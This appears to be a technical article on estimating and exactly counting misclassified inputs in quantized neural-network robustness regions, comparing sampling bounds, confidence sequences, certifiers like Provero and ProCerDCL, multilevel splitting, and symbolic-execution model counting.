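|---|---|---|
| Inputs run (n) | 2,940,000 | 72,000,000 |
| Share of the region run | 0.1% | 1.9% |
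| Average number of errors in such a sample | 0.37 | at least 190 |
| Certain bounds if no error turns up | 0.001 to 1 | 0.019 to 1 |
| Certain bounds if every input is an error | 0 to 0.999 | 0 to 0.981 |

In region 2, a sample of this size will often contain none of the 374 errors. In that case, the only certain conclusion is that R is at least 0.001. The sample's error rate is also a poor estimate when errors are this rare, because it is zero if the sample contains no errors and 2.7 times the true rate if it contains one.

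In region 3, the sampler would probably find errors and so prove that the region is not perfectly robust. With 190 errors, the upper bound would be 0.99999995. The error rate in the sample would be 2.6 in a million, which matches the share that VerQ2 had counted when it stopped, but k/N would be about 54 times smaller.

The last row shows that if a network mislabelled every input the sampler ran in 30 minutes, the upper bound in region 3 would fall by only 0.019. To prove that R is below 0.99, the program would need to find more than 38.5 million errors, which would take at least 16 minutes even if every run found one. The lower bound can't reach 1 until the program has run every input, so, as Downing and Bultan explain, a partial sample without errors can't distinguish a perfectly robust region from one with a few errors.

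A faster program narrows the gap in proportion to its speed. Compiled code might reach 1.9 million inputs a second, which would cover 4.7% of region 2 in 73.5 seconds. The certain bounds therefore become informative only when the program can run on a large part of the region, and then it may be worth waiting for the exact answer. Even at the slower speed, the program takes 0.03 seconds to run on every input in the region with 1,089 inputs.

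### Drawing without repeats

A program can sample from a region by numbering its inputs from 0 to N − 1 and drawing numbers, as *Efficient Random Sampling* (2016) notes for sets in general. It converts each number back into an input by repeated division. In the region with two features of 33 values each, input 500 is 15 × 33 + 5, so the features are 15 and 5 steps above their lowest values. If the region has extra conditions, the program can draw from the whole box and discard inputs that violate them, which would be about half of the inputs drawn in the breast cancer tests.

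The program then has to avoid drawing a number twice. The simplest way is to store every number drawn and draw again whenever a number repeats. After t different inputs, the next draw is a repeat with probability t/N, so repeats are rare at first and very common near the end. Programs usually store the numbers in a hash table, which finds an entry without searching through the others. *Efficient Random Sampling* warns that a large table becomes slow because most lookups miss the processor's fast cache memory. That delay hardly matters when each network run takes 25 microseconds, but it could matter in a program 47 times faster.

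The store can also be a table with one bit for every input in the region, so its size depends on the size of the region instead of the sample. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024), a retrospective on a program that scans the internet, describes using such a table to filter out duplicate replies. The table took 512 MB for 2³² addresses, but covering 2⁴⁸ combinations of address and port would have needed 35 TB, so the developers gave it up.

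Shuffling avoids redraws. The program lists all the numbers, picks a random position, takes the number there and moves the last number on the list into the gap, which shortens the list by one. With the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, picking position 2 yields 2 and moves 5 into its place. If position 2 comes up again, it yields 5. A full list of billions takes a lot of memory and has to be written out before the first draw. Ting's version stores only the positions whose contents have changed, which on average never exceed a quarter of N. It uses one random draw per input and works without a sample size set in advance, so it suits a time budget.

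A program can avoid repeating inputs without storing the ones it has already drawn by using a one-to-one function that scrambles the numbers from 0 to N − 1. It applies the function to 0, 1, 2 and so on, and only has to remember how far it has counted. No input repeats because no two numbers give the same result. Black and Rogaway, in *Ciphers with Arbitrary Finite Domains*, build such functions from ciphers, which are one-to-one because a message has to be recoverable. Their ciphers work on ranges whose size is a power of two, such as 2³², so a result can be N or more. When that happens, the program encrypts the result again until it gets a number below N. For region 3 this takes about 1.1 cipher calls per input, and the average never exceeds two.

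These are the costs for 72 million different inputs from region 3, assuming four bytes per stored number:

| Method | Memory | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Hash table of numbers drawn | 288 MB plus spare room | about 680,000 redraws |
| One bit per input | 482 MB | about 680,000 redraws |
| Full shuffled list | 15.4 GB | writing out the list first |
| List of changed positions only | about 565 MB plus spare room | table lookups, no redraws |
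| One-to-one scrambling function | a counter and a key | about 1.1 cipher calls per input |

A scrambling function also lets several machines share the work, because each can process its own range of the count independently. However, the order only looks random. Black and Rogaway prove that their repeated enciphering gives a truly random order if the cipher is ideal, but for sets of about 2³⁰ to 2⁶⁰ elements, none of their methods is both practical and backed by a strong proof. All three Parkinson's regions fall in this range. Preshing (2012), in *How to Generate a Sequence of Unique Random Integers*, tested a simple function for 32-bit numbers, which passed 140 of 144 checks in a demanding set of randomness tests.

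The certain bounds hold even if the inputs are drawn in an imperfectly random order, because they require only that the inputs be distinct. However, such an order can distort the rate observed in the sample. *Ten Years of ZMap* reports that the scanner Masscan finds notably fewer hosts than ZMap, probably because of biases in how it randomizes addresses.

For a small sample from a large region, a tester may decide to ignore repeats. In n draws with repeats allowed from a region of size N, the average number of repeats is about n²/(2N) when n is much smaller than N. This agrees with Preshing's figures, in which 10 million draws from 4.29 billion numbers yield about 9,988,367 different ones, so about 0.1% are repeats. For region 2, the formula gives about 1,500 repeats in 2.94 million draws in 73.5 seconds, a negligible loss of time.

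Strictly, though, bounds computed from all the draws would no longer be certain, because repeated inputs could be counted more than once. The upper bound is easy to fix if the program stores the misclassified inputs it finds, usually a short list, and counts each only once. Fixing the lower bound would also require a record of every correctly classified input drawn.

As the region grows, repeats become rarer and the certain bounds become less useful. If each of the 22 Parkinson's features can take seven values, 72 million draws have less than one chance in a thousand of containing any repeat. But those draws cover about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the region, so the certain bounds remain practically at 0 and 1.

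## Confidence bounds from the same sample

The certain bounds hold whatever order a program draws its inputs in. When that order is random, the same n results support a much stronger conclusion, because a random sample from a region with many misclassified inputs rarely contains only a few of them. This conclusion can be wrong, but a procedure for computing 95% confidence bounds gives a false bound for at most 5% of the samples it could draw.

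All of that chance comes from the random draw. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* that the set being sampled is fixed, so the method needs no assumption about how the set's values are distributed. It works even if all the errors are in one corner of the region. It does need a random sample, so inputs chosen by an attack can't count towards n or k.

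### How many errors a sample contains

If a region of N inputs has K misclassified ones, the number k found in n draws without replacement follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

The denominator counts all possible samples, which are equally likely, and the numerator counts those with exactly k errors. In network A's region, where N = 1,089 and K = 12, a sample of 100 inputs contains 1.1 errors on average, with these probabilities:

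| Errors in the sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 31.3% | 38.4% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 1.9% |

A tester knows k and has to infer K. Suppose the sample contains one error. For each candidate value of K, the formula gives the probability of finding at most one error. That probability is 69.7% for K = 12, 5.4% for K = 48 and 4.9% for K = 49. The 95% upper bound on K is the largest value for which this probability exceeds 5%, here 48, so the 95% lower bound on R is 1 − 48/1,089, or 0.956. The certain bounds from the same 100 runs only place R between 0.09 and 0.999.

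The bound falls below the true K only when k is so low that a region with K errors would produce a count that low at most 5% of the time. The bound is therefore false at most 5% of the time.

The tester calculates a lower bound on K the same way, using the probability of finding at least k errors. For a two-sided 95% confidence interval, the tester allows each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong. A sample of 72 million inputs from region 3 would contain about 190 errors if K is 10,179. Finding 190 errors would let the tester conclude with 95% confidence that K is between about 8,800 and 11,700, and R between 0.9999970 and 0.9999977. The certain bounds on R from the same sample are 0.019 and 0.99999995.

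### What drawing without repeats adds

The sample rate k/n has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)),

where p = K/N is the misclassified share. The first factor is the value for draws with repeats. The second, called the finite-population correction, shrinks as the sample uses up the region and reaches zero when n = N. After 545 of network A's 1,089 inputs, the variance is exactly half of what it would be with repeats.

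In a region of billions of points, the correction hardly matters. After 2.94 million draws from region 2 it is 0.9995, so avoiding repeats narrows a confidence interval by about 0.05%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas reach the same conclusion for their own bounds, where the gain is negligible while n is at most around the square root of N and substantial once n is a sizeable fraction of N.

Ignoring the correction is safe, at least for standard bounds. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) recalls Hoeffding's 1963 result that the expected value of any continuous convex function of a sum of draws is no larger without replacement than with it. The usual proofs of Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a sample average strays from the true average, rest on such an expected value. A fixed-sample bound of this kind that holds for independent draws therefore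 also holds for draws without replacement.

### A sample without errors

If a share p of a large region is misclassified, n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00. So when a sample contains no errors, the misclassified share is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 4.6/n with 99% confidence. In small regions the exact bound is a little tighter. If 100 draws from 1,089 inputs contain no errors, the exact 95% bound is 30 misclassified inputs, compared with 32 from 3/n.

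In region 2, the 2.94 million draws that fit into 73.5 seconds have a 69% chance of missing all 374 errors. If they do, the confidence bound is K ≤ 3,006, or R ≥ 0.99999898. The bound holds, since the true value of R is 0.99999987. The same draws establish with certainty only that R ≥ 0.001.

A clean sample of this size cannot establish that R equals 1. If the region had a single misclassified input, the program would miss it with probability 1 − n/N, which is 99.9% here. To rule out K = 1 at 95% confidence, the program would have to test 95% of the region, which takes 19.5 hours. Testing the whole region takes 20.5 hours and gives a certain answer.

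### Stopping at a time limit

These bounds assume that the results don't affect n. A time limit usually satisfies this assumption because a feedforward network does the same arithmetic for every input, so the number of runs that fit into 30 minutes doesn't depend on the labels it outputs. In the VerQ2 study's equal-time comparison, the sampler runs for as long as VerQ2 took, which may depend on the errors in the region. But the region is fixed and VerQ2's running time doesn't depend on the order of the draws, so n still counts as fixed.

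The assumption can fail in small ways. For example, if the program pauses to save every misclassified input to disk, samples with many errors end up smaller. The tester can avoid this by measuring the program's speed and setting n before the first draw.

Deciding when to stop sampling by looking at the results is a more serious breach. Suppose a tester wants to show that less than 1% of a very large region is misclassified. At 95% confidence, 299 draws with no errors are enough. If an error turns up, the tester extends the sample to 473 draws, which allows one error, and then if necessary to 628, which allows two. A region with exactly 1% errors would pass each of these tests alone slightly less than 5% of the time. When the tester uses them in turn, the region passes 9.3% of the time, and every further extension raises that figure.

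Stopping at the first error makes the estimated error rate too high on average. If one input in a thousand is misclassified and the program stops at the first error, having tested n inputs, its estimate of 1/n averages 0.0069, about seven times the true rate.

### Bounds that hold at every moment

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas fix this with a confidence sequence, which gives a set of possible values for K after every draw. With 95% confidence, all of these sets contain the true K at once. The tester can watch the results, stop at any time for any reason, and still report the current set.

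For labels that are either right or wrong, the construction starts by giving every possible K a weight. After each draw, the program updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which raises the weights of values that made the result likely and lowers the others. The program removes a value of K from the confidence set when its weight falls to a twentieth of its starting value.

The ratio of the true K's starting weight to its current weight begins at 1, and before every draw its expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with these properties has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The true K leaves the set only if the ratio reaches 20, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving.

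The guarantee holds for any starting weights, provided every possible K has a positive weight and the tester chooses the weights before the first draw. The weights affect only how tight the bound is. With equal weights, n clean draws rule out every K that would give a clean sample with probability 0.05/(n + 1) or less. In region 2 this limits the misclassified share to 6.1 in a million, six times the fixed-sample bound. A tester who expects very few errors can get a tighter bound with weights from the beta-binomial family that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use. Setting its two parameters to 1 and 3,000,000 makes the expected share about one in three million and gives a limit of 1.25 in a million.

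| Bound after 2.94 million clean draws from region 2 | R is at least | Allows stopping at will |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.001 | yes |
| 95%, n fixed in advance | 0.99999898 | no |
| 95% confidence sequence, equal weights | 0.9999939 | yes |
| 95% confidence sequence, weights favouring few errors | 0.99999875 | yes |

So a tester who chooses the weights well loses very little by being free to stop at any time. Confidence sequences also settle coarse questions quickly. With 1,000 balls in an urn, 650 of them green, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas needed 61 draws in one run to conclude that most were green. In a simulated opinion poll with the same split, they needed 123. If the draws continue until the enumeration is complete, the confidence set contains only the true K.

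Later work extends the idea beyond right-or-wrong results. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes a general way to adapt a confidence sequence for bounded random values to sampling without replacement. It mentions vote auditing as a use, where a tight sequence lets officials finish checking the count sooner.

### Provero: testing against a threshold

Testers often want to know only whether the misclassified share is acceptably small. Provero, a tool built by Baluta and colleagues, checks this. The user picks a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the share is at most θ, Provero returns yes with probability at least 1 − δ. If the share exceeds θ + η, it returns no with probability at least 1 − δ. Between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

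The direct method is to estimate the share to within η/2 and compare the estimate with the threshold θ. By a Chernoff bound, this takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws, however far the true share is from the threshold. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is 55 million draws. Baluta and colleagues estimate that this would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for a 152-layer image classifier that takes 70.9 milliseconds per run.

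Provero saves draws by first testing easier claims. Its basic test takes two values θ₁ < θ₂ and distinguishes a share of at most θ₁ from one above θ₂. It needs

(√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

draws, so a wide gap is cheap. With δ = 0.01, telling a share of at most 0.1 from one above 0.2 takes about 640 draws. Telling it from one above 0.101 takes 4.6 million.

Provero first tests the widest gap on each side of the threshold, from 0 to θ and from θ + η to 1. If the test on the lower gap returns yes, it concludes that the share is below θ. If the test on the upper gap returns no, it concludes that the share is above θ + η. If neither test gives such an answer, it halves both gaps by moving their far ends towards the threshold, then tests again. It runs the expensive test between θ and θ + η only when both gaps have shrunk to η. Since each test can err, Provero divides δ by the largest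 number of tests it might run.

In the example with θ = 0.1, a true share of 0.3 is far enough from the threshold that Provero needs only 4,246 draws to return "no". When the share is very close to the threshold, it needs roughly as many draws as direct estimation.

Provero can handle very large networks because it only runs them and uses the labels they output. Baluta and colleagues tested 38 networks with between 3,010 and 49.8 million hidden units, allowing 600 seconds per image for the 33 smaller networks and 2,000 for the five largest. Provero left fewer than 5% of cases undecided on the smaller networks and fewer than 2% on the larger ones. The verifier ERAN ran out of time on all five large networks, but it had the harder task of proving that no misclassified input exists.

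In one set of tests on the smaller networks, θ was 0.0001 and the tolerance η was 0.001, so a yes from Provero rules out only shares above 0.0011. Provero used 80,424 draws on average, 687 times fewer than direct estimation. But a tester who fixes the number of draws in advance can use the zero-error rule to establish the same limit at 99% confidence with about 4,200 clean draws. The limit is also far too coarse for the Parkinson's regions. The share in region 2 is about one in eight million, so at these settings Provero would almost certainly give regions 1 and 2 the same yes.

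### Later certifiers

In their work on ε-weakened robustness, Huang and colleagues replace Provero's series of tests with a single test. The user sets separate limits on the chance of failing a good region and the chance of passing a bad one, and the test compares the average of one sample of fixed size with a cut-off. They calculate the cut-off by treating the average as normally distributed, so the error rates are approximate. When the permitted share of adversarial examples is 0.01, they require a sample of more than 891 inputs before using this approximation.

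The cut-off formula as printed appears to contain a mistake. It uses ε(1 − ε) as the standard deviation of a single result, but the correct value is the square root of that. For ε = 0.01, this makes the safety margin ten times too small, so a region right at the limit would pass about 43% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

In *ProCerDCL*, the direct successor to Provero, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study compilers that rewrite a network to run faster, which can change its rounding and occasionally its labels. Their tool draws inputs one after another, keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on the share, and stops as soon as the upper bound is at or below θ or the lower bound is above θ + η. Both bounds allow for repeated checking, either because they form a confidence sequence or because the tool splits δ over all the planned checks. If neither condition holds by a preset number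 of draws, the tool returns the verdict "none". It does not estimate the share or use a series of gaps.

ProCerDCL's guarantee is stricter than Provero's. A yes from ProCerDCL means that the share is at most θ, so a yes for a share between θ and θ + η counts as an error. Li and colleagues compared the tools on a task in which each tool searches for the largest region around an input that still passes. With θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and δ = 1%, on four networks and 50 inputs each, the version of ProCerDCL with a confidence sequence used between 83,000 and 130,000 draws per search on average, and Provero used between 349,000 and 509,000. Across both kinds of bound, Provero used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as ProCerDCL.

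Part of that gap arises because ProCerDCL can decline to give a verdict. When Li and colleagues made it always answer yes or no, under Provero's weaker guarantee, Provero still used 2.3 to 2.5 times as many draws. In runs on simulated results with known error shares, the normal version of ProCerDCL gave no verdict in 88% to 100% of the runs with shares close to the threshold θ. It gave no false yes in 5,000 runs with shares above θ + η, and no false no in 5,000 runs with shares below θ.

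A search like this can take 22 to 32 tests, each with at most a 1% chance of error. These chances add up, so the final answer has a guaranteed confidence of only 68% to 78%. Li and colleagues found that guaranteeing 99% confidence for the whole search takes about 1.5 times as many draws.

Separate 95% bounds for the 160 Parkinson's regions in the VerQ2 study could be false for eight regions on average. To be 95% confident that all 160 bounds hold, the tester can divide the 5% chance of a false bound by 160, which raises the zero-error bound only from 3/n to about 8.1/n.

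These bounds apply only to inputs in the regions that the tester sampled. To address inputs beyond those regions, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, sample whole images, use a verifier to find how far each can change before its label changes, and compute a confidence interval for the size of change that all but, say, 5% of images withstand. Their interval accounts for uncertainty from sampling images, whereas a bound on R accounts for uncertainty from sampling perturbations around one image.

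### When errors are too rare for plain sampling

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a sampler needs about 3/p draws, where p is the true share of errors. For region 2, that is about 23.5 million draws, which take ten minutes at 25 microseconds each. Estimating p with a standard deviation of 10% of its value takes 623 million draws, about a fifth of the region, and 4.3 hours. Drawing without repeats does help here, since sampling with repeats would need 789 million draws.

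Larger regions can contain much rarer errors. If only 10⁻¹⁵ of the inputs are errors, a sampler at the same speed would need over 2,000 years to have a good chance of finding one. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, ran into this problem with a small six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already determined which of 500 properties of the network could be violated, and 172 could. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property found no violation for eight of those 172.

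Those draws took about three minutes per property, or about 56 million a second. At that speed, a program could enumerate region 1 in about a minute.

Webb and colleagues found violations of all 172 properties with multilevel splitting, an older technique for estimating the probability of rare events. It needs a score that shows how close an input is to being an error. For a classifier, they use the highest output among the wrong labels minus the output of the correct one, so an input is an error when its score reaches zero. The procedure then climbs towards zero in stages:

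1. Draw 10,000 inputs at random and compute their scores.
2. Set a level at the score that the top tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps within the region, rejecting any step that would take its score below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new inputs until the level reaches zero.

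Each stage multiplies the estimate by about 0.1, except the last, which multiplies it by the fraction of the inputs that are errors. An error share of 10⁻¹⁵ takes 15 factors of 0.1, or about 140 million runs at 10 million per round of moves. Plain sampling would need 3 × 10¹⁵ runs to find a single error. For region 2, the method would need about 60 million runs. If the inputs at each stage were independent, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 8%, and plain sampling would need roughly ten times as many runs for similar accuracy.

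A typical run on the collision network took three seconds. Where errors were common enough for plain sampling to measure, the two methods agreed closely, and 30 repeated runs of splitting gave very similar results. Webb and colleagues also applied splitting to an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took five to fifteen minutes.

The theory that makes splitting's estimates unbiased assumes that scores vary continuously, but in the 8-bit fixed-point format every score is a multiple of 1/16. As a result, the published procedure can run forever. If the level has reached −1/16 and fewer than a tenth of the inputs at or above it are errors, the top tenth includes inputs at −1/16, so the level does not rise.

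Splitting also gives a weaker guarantee than plain sampling. Any error it finds is real and proves that R is below 1, but its estimate of the share has no confidence bound. The copies in step 3 start out identical, and if the random steps don't move them far enough, they may all stay in one part of the region while the errors lie in another. Baluta and colleagues name the lack of a user-chosen confidence level as the main difference from Provero.

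When there are no errors, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum and report a share of zero. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. For a finite region, 1/N is a more natural minimum, because the share is either zero or at least 1/N, which is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for region 2. An estimate below 1/N suggests that the region is perfectly robust but doesn't prove it, because the estimate may be too low.

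## Exact counts by symbolic execution and model counting

A formal method can find K without running every input. Large groups of inputs switch the same hidden nodes on and off, and the network applies one formula to each group, apart from rounding. A program can then use that formula to count the inputs in the group that change label.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem model counting. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) illustrates it with the formula "(p or not q) and (q or not p)", where p and q can each be true or false. The count is 2, because the formula holds only when p and q are both true or both false.

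### Following a set of inputs through network P

VerQ2 combines model counting with symbolic execution, which replaces a program's inputs with symbols and follows every path that some input could take. The conditions it collects along each path describe exactly the inputs that take that path.

Network P, with its region of 81 inputs, is small enough to follow by hand. VerQ2 turns fixed-point numbers into whole numbers, which in the 8-bit format means multiplying them by 16. If a stands for 16x₀ and b for 16x₁, then a runs from 4 to 12 and b from −8 to 0, and the network becomes:

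- h₀ = ReLU(a + 2b + 4)
- h₁ = ReLU(−a + b + 8)
- y₀ = h₀
- y₁ = −h₀ + 2h₁ + 3

ReLU keeps a hidden node's value from going below 0, and the value cannot exceed 127, which represents 7.9375. VerQ2 therefore creates three branches at each node: the sum is at or below the lower limit, at or above the upper limit, or between them. In the first two branches, the node's value is a known constant. In the third, VerQ2 gives the node a new symbol and adds conditions that make the symbol equal the rounded sum.

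Before following a branch, VerQ2 uses the constraint solver Z3 to check whether any input meets all the conditions so far. VerQ2 drops the branch if no input does, and keeps it if Z3 can't determine this. Keeping an empty branch may waste time but doesn't distort the count, because the conditions still apply and the branch adds zero to it.

For network P, the search goes as follows:

1. At h₀, the sum is at most 16, so no input reaches the upper limit. The other two branches both contain inputs.
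2. If h₀ is 0, then b is at most −4, which forces h₁ to be 0 as well. Only one branch continues.
3. If h₀ is positive, h₁ can be 0 or positive, so two branches continue.
4. The output nodes also have three branches each, with limits of −128 and 127. P's outputs stay well inside those limits, so only the middle branch continues.

This leaves three complete routes. At the end of each route, called a leaf, VerQ2 adds the condition that the label changes and counts the inputs that meet it. P assigns label 1 when y₁ > y₀, which simplifies to 2h₀ < 2h₁ + 3.

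| Route | Inputs | Misclassified inputs |
|---|---|---|
| h₀ = 0, h₁ = 0 | 25 | 25 |
| h₀ positive, h₁ = 0 | 46 | 4 |
| h₀ positive, h₁ positive | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 81 | 30 |

On the first route, the condition is 0 < 3, so every input that follows this route is an error. On the second, the condition holds only when h₀ is 1, which happens for four inputs. On the third, it holds only for a = 4 and b = −3. The total of 30 errors matches the count from running all 81 inputs.

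### Rounding as integer arithmetic

Every weight in P is a whole number, so its products need no rounding. Weights are usually fractions, though, and the product of two multiples of 1/16 is a multiple of 1/256. For example, if x₀ = a/16, the sum at the node ReLU(0.1875x₀ − 0.125) is s = 3a − 32 in units of 1/256, and the network rounds it to the nearest sixteenth.

Downing and colleagues replace the rounding step with two inequalities. With 4 fractional bits, the rounded value is n exactly when

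16n − 8 ≤ s < 16n + 8.

The node outputs 0 when the rounded value is 0 or less, which means s < 8. That gives 3a < 40, so the node is off for every a up to 13. Without rounding, it would be off only when 3a ≤ 32, or up to a = 10. For a = 11, 12 and 13, a method that ignored rounding would put the input on the wrong route.

The next layer then uses n as the rounded value. Each leaf therefore has more symbols than the network has features, but the features determine the extra symbols, so the count does not increase.

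### Counting the solutions at a leaf

VerQ2 can count solutions in two ways. It can use the symbolic counter ABC, which builds a finite-state automaton that accepts exactly the solutions and derives their number from the automaton's structure, without finding them one at a time. It can also use the solver Z3, which finds one solution, after which VerQ2 adds a condition that excludes it and runs Z3 again until no solution remains.

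The loop needs one solver call per solution, plus a last call to confirm that there are no more. On P's second route, it would find the four misclassified inputs and stop at the fifth call.

VerQ2 also has to count all the inputs in the region to get N, and the loop is slow at this. Downing and colleagues timed both counters on regions from the Iris data, whose features have 17 values each. With two features free, Z3 took 2.80 seconds to list the 289 inputs and ABC took 0.01 seconds. With four features allowed to vary by up to 0.2, Z3 took 80.38 seconds and ABC still took 0.01 seconds. VerQ2 therefore uses ABC to compute N.

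At the leaves, the conditions describe the network as well as the region, and the ranking is less clear. Downing and colleagues tested 16 Iris networks on ten regions each, with two features free and a limit of 600 seconds that ABC could overrun. Grouping their results by depth gives:

| | Z3 loop | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer: exact counts out of 60 | 60 | 33 |
| One hidden layer: average time | 18 s | 507 s |
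| Two or three hidden layers: exact counts out of 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Two or three hidden layers: average time | 67 s | 120 s |

Downing and colleagues chose Z3 for the leaves because it was faster on every network. But on the deeper networks, ABC finished every count, while Z3 failed to finish a quarter of them. Time was not the main obstacle, since on one network with three layers of 15 nodes, Z3 completed only one count in ten even though its runs averaged 110 seconds. Most of those runs must have stopped because the solver returned "unknown". For each of the 16 networks, one of the two counters got all ten counts right, so a tool that switched to ABC when Z3 failed might have completed all 160.

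The regions in this test are tiny. At 25 microseconds per input, running a network on 289 inputs takes about 7 milliseconds, so even the faster counter was thousands of times slower than enumeration. The test helps in choosing between counters but doesn't justify using one on regions this small.

Two other symbolic counters, Barvinok and LattE, could not solve even simple leaf constraints within an hour. Both use an algorithm that is fast for a fixed number of variables but slows sharply as variables are added. Zhang and colleagues put LattE's practical limit at around 16 variables, or 7 for hard random cases. A leaf can have one extra variable for every active node, which probably explains the failures.

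VerQ2 makes the Z3 loop practical by counting misclassified inputs instead of correctly classified ones. Listing the 289 Iris inputs took about 10 milliseconds per solution, about 400 times as long as running the network once. In region 2 of the Parkinson's tests, the loop has to find only 374 misclassified inputs. Finding the 2.95 billion correctly classified ones would take about 11 months at 10 milliseconds each, and the conditions at a leaf are harder than those in the Iris test. If a leaf contains no misclassified input, one call to Z3 is enough, so the method works best on perfectly robust regions, which made up 114 of the 119 regions for which VerQ2 found an exact count.

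### The size of the search tree

Each node has three branches, so the number of routes could triple at every node. Downing and colleagues give the worst case as on the order of 3 to the power of the number of hidden and output nodes. The Parkinson's network has two hidden layers of 15 nodes and two outputs, which gives 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, routes. This is far more than the number of inputs in any of its three regions.

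The actual number of routes is much smaller, because most branches are empty. P has four nodes, so a full tree would have 81 leaves and take 120 feasibility checks, but the actual tree has three leaves and takes 27 checks. The number of non-empty routes also can't exceed N, since each input follows exactly one route. Symbolic execution is therefore worthwhile when a typical route contains enough inputs to make up for the much greater computation the solver needs per step.

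Downing and colleagues added two shortcuts that avoid calls to Z3:

- Sign tracking records what VerQ2 knows about the sign of each value, such as "zero or positive". In network P, y₀ equals h₀, which is never negative, so y₀ can't reach its lower limit of −128. VerQ2 can drop that branch without calling the solver.
- Model reuse keeps a known solution from the previous step. The three branches cover every possibility, so this solution must fall into one of them, which proves that branch feasible. The original input of P has a = 8 and b = −4, which makes the sum at h₀ equal to 4, so it falls into the middle branch.

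Each shortcut saved time on the Iris networks, and using both saved more. The gain grew with the number of hidden nodes. It was modest on the other networks, where VerQ2 ran on average 1.43 times as fast for Parkinson's with three free features and 1.13 times as fast for breast cancer with five. These averages exclude regions that timed out both with and without the shortcuts.

A program can also collect routes without building the tree from the top. In *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020) run the network on concrete inputs and record the conditions for each route the inputs follow. Their tool, SpaceScanner, quickly rejects later inputs that follow a known route. It then measures how much of the input space each route covers, which gives sound limits that tighten as it explores more routes.

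### Splitting the region into boxes

Exact counting does not require a special tool for following routes. The method of Marzari and colleagues uses an ordinary yes-or-no verifier and cuts the region into boxes:

1. Use the verifier to check whether the box contains a violation. If it doesn't, the box adds nothing to the count.
2. Otherwise, check whether the box contains an input that meets the requirement. If it doesn't, add the whole box to the count.
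3. If the box contains both, cut it in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

Their example is the two-input network whose output should never fall below zero, on a grid of 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The whole square contains both a violation, at (1, 0), and safe points, so the method cuts it into halves of 51 and 50 columns, or 5,151 and 5,050 points. Both halves must contain violations, because there are 8,951 in total, more than either half can hold. The method keeps cutting until every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The unsafe boxes contain 8,951 points in total and the safe ones 1,250.

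The verifier has to be complete. Marzari and colleagues warn that an incomplete one can make the final count too high.

If each cut halves the longer side, the method divides network P's inputs into 20 boxes, ten safe and ten unsafe. The largest unsafe box holds 12 inputs, but 13 of the 20 boxes hold only one or two. Including the boxes it had to cut, the method examines 39 boxes and calls the verifier 68 times, which hardly improves on running the network 81 times.

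The small boxes lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. A slanted boundary doesn't follow the sides of any box, so the method has to keep cutting the boxes there until each holds a single point or a short row of points. On a grid with m values per input, such a boundary passes through roughly m points in two dimensions and m⁴ in five. Without a grid, the cutting would never end.

Marzari and colleagues timed the method on small networks with two hidden layers of 32 nodes. For three networks with two inputs, it took between 196 and 234 minutes and found violation rates of 20.78%, 55.22% and 68.05%. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours on any network, so they used a method that only bounds the count.

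Enumeration would have been far quicker than splitting for the two-input networks. An appendix gives a grid step of 0.001 for the main tests, which makes 1,001 × 1,001 = 1,002,001 points, though another setting in the same appendix implies a coarser grid of about 260,000 to 520,000 points. Even on the finer grid, at 25 microseconds per point, enumeration would take 25 seconds, about 1/500 of the time splitting took. With five inputs, the same step gives about 10¹⁵ points, which would take 800 years, so neither method is practical.

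Each verifier call can also be slow. In a separate test on ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, one check took about 8 seconds when a violation existed and 74 to 85 seconds when none did. Smaller boxes are easier to check, but a count can need very many. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, a 2025 paper in the same line of work, still calls exact enumeration of the violating inputs computationally prohibitive and uses probabilistic methods instead.

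### What #P-completeness implies

Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete by turning logical formulas into networks. Each input is 0 (false) or 1 (true). "Not x" becomes 1 − x. An "or" of several terms becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of the terms), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The output node adds up the values of the "or" clauses, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when all of them hold.

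The two clauses of the formula with p and q become 1 − ReLU(q − p) and 1 − ReLU(p − q), and their sum is 2 only when p equals q. If an output of 2 counts as a violation, the network has two violations among its four inputs, one for each solution of the formula. Because the translation always preserves the number of solutions, a fast exact counter for networks would also be a fast exact counter for logical formulas. It would also solve NP-complete problems, since a formula has a solution exactly when its count is above zero.

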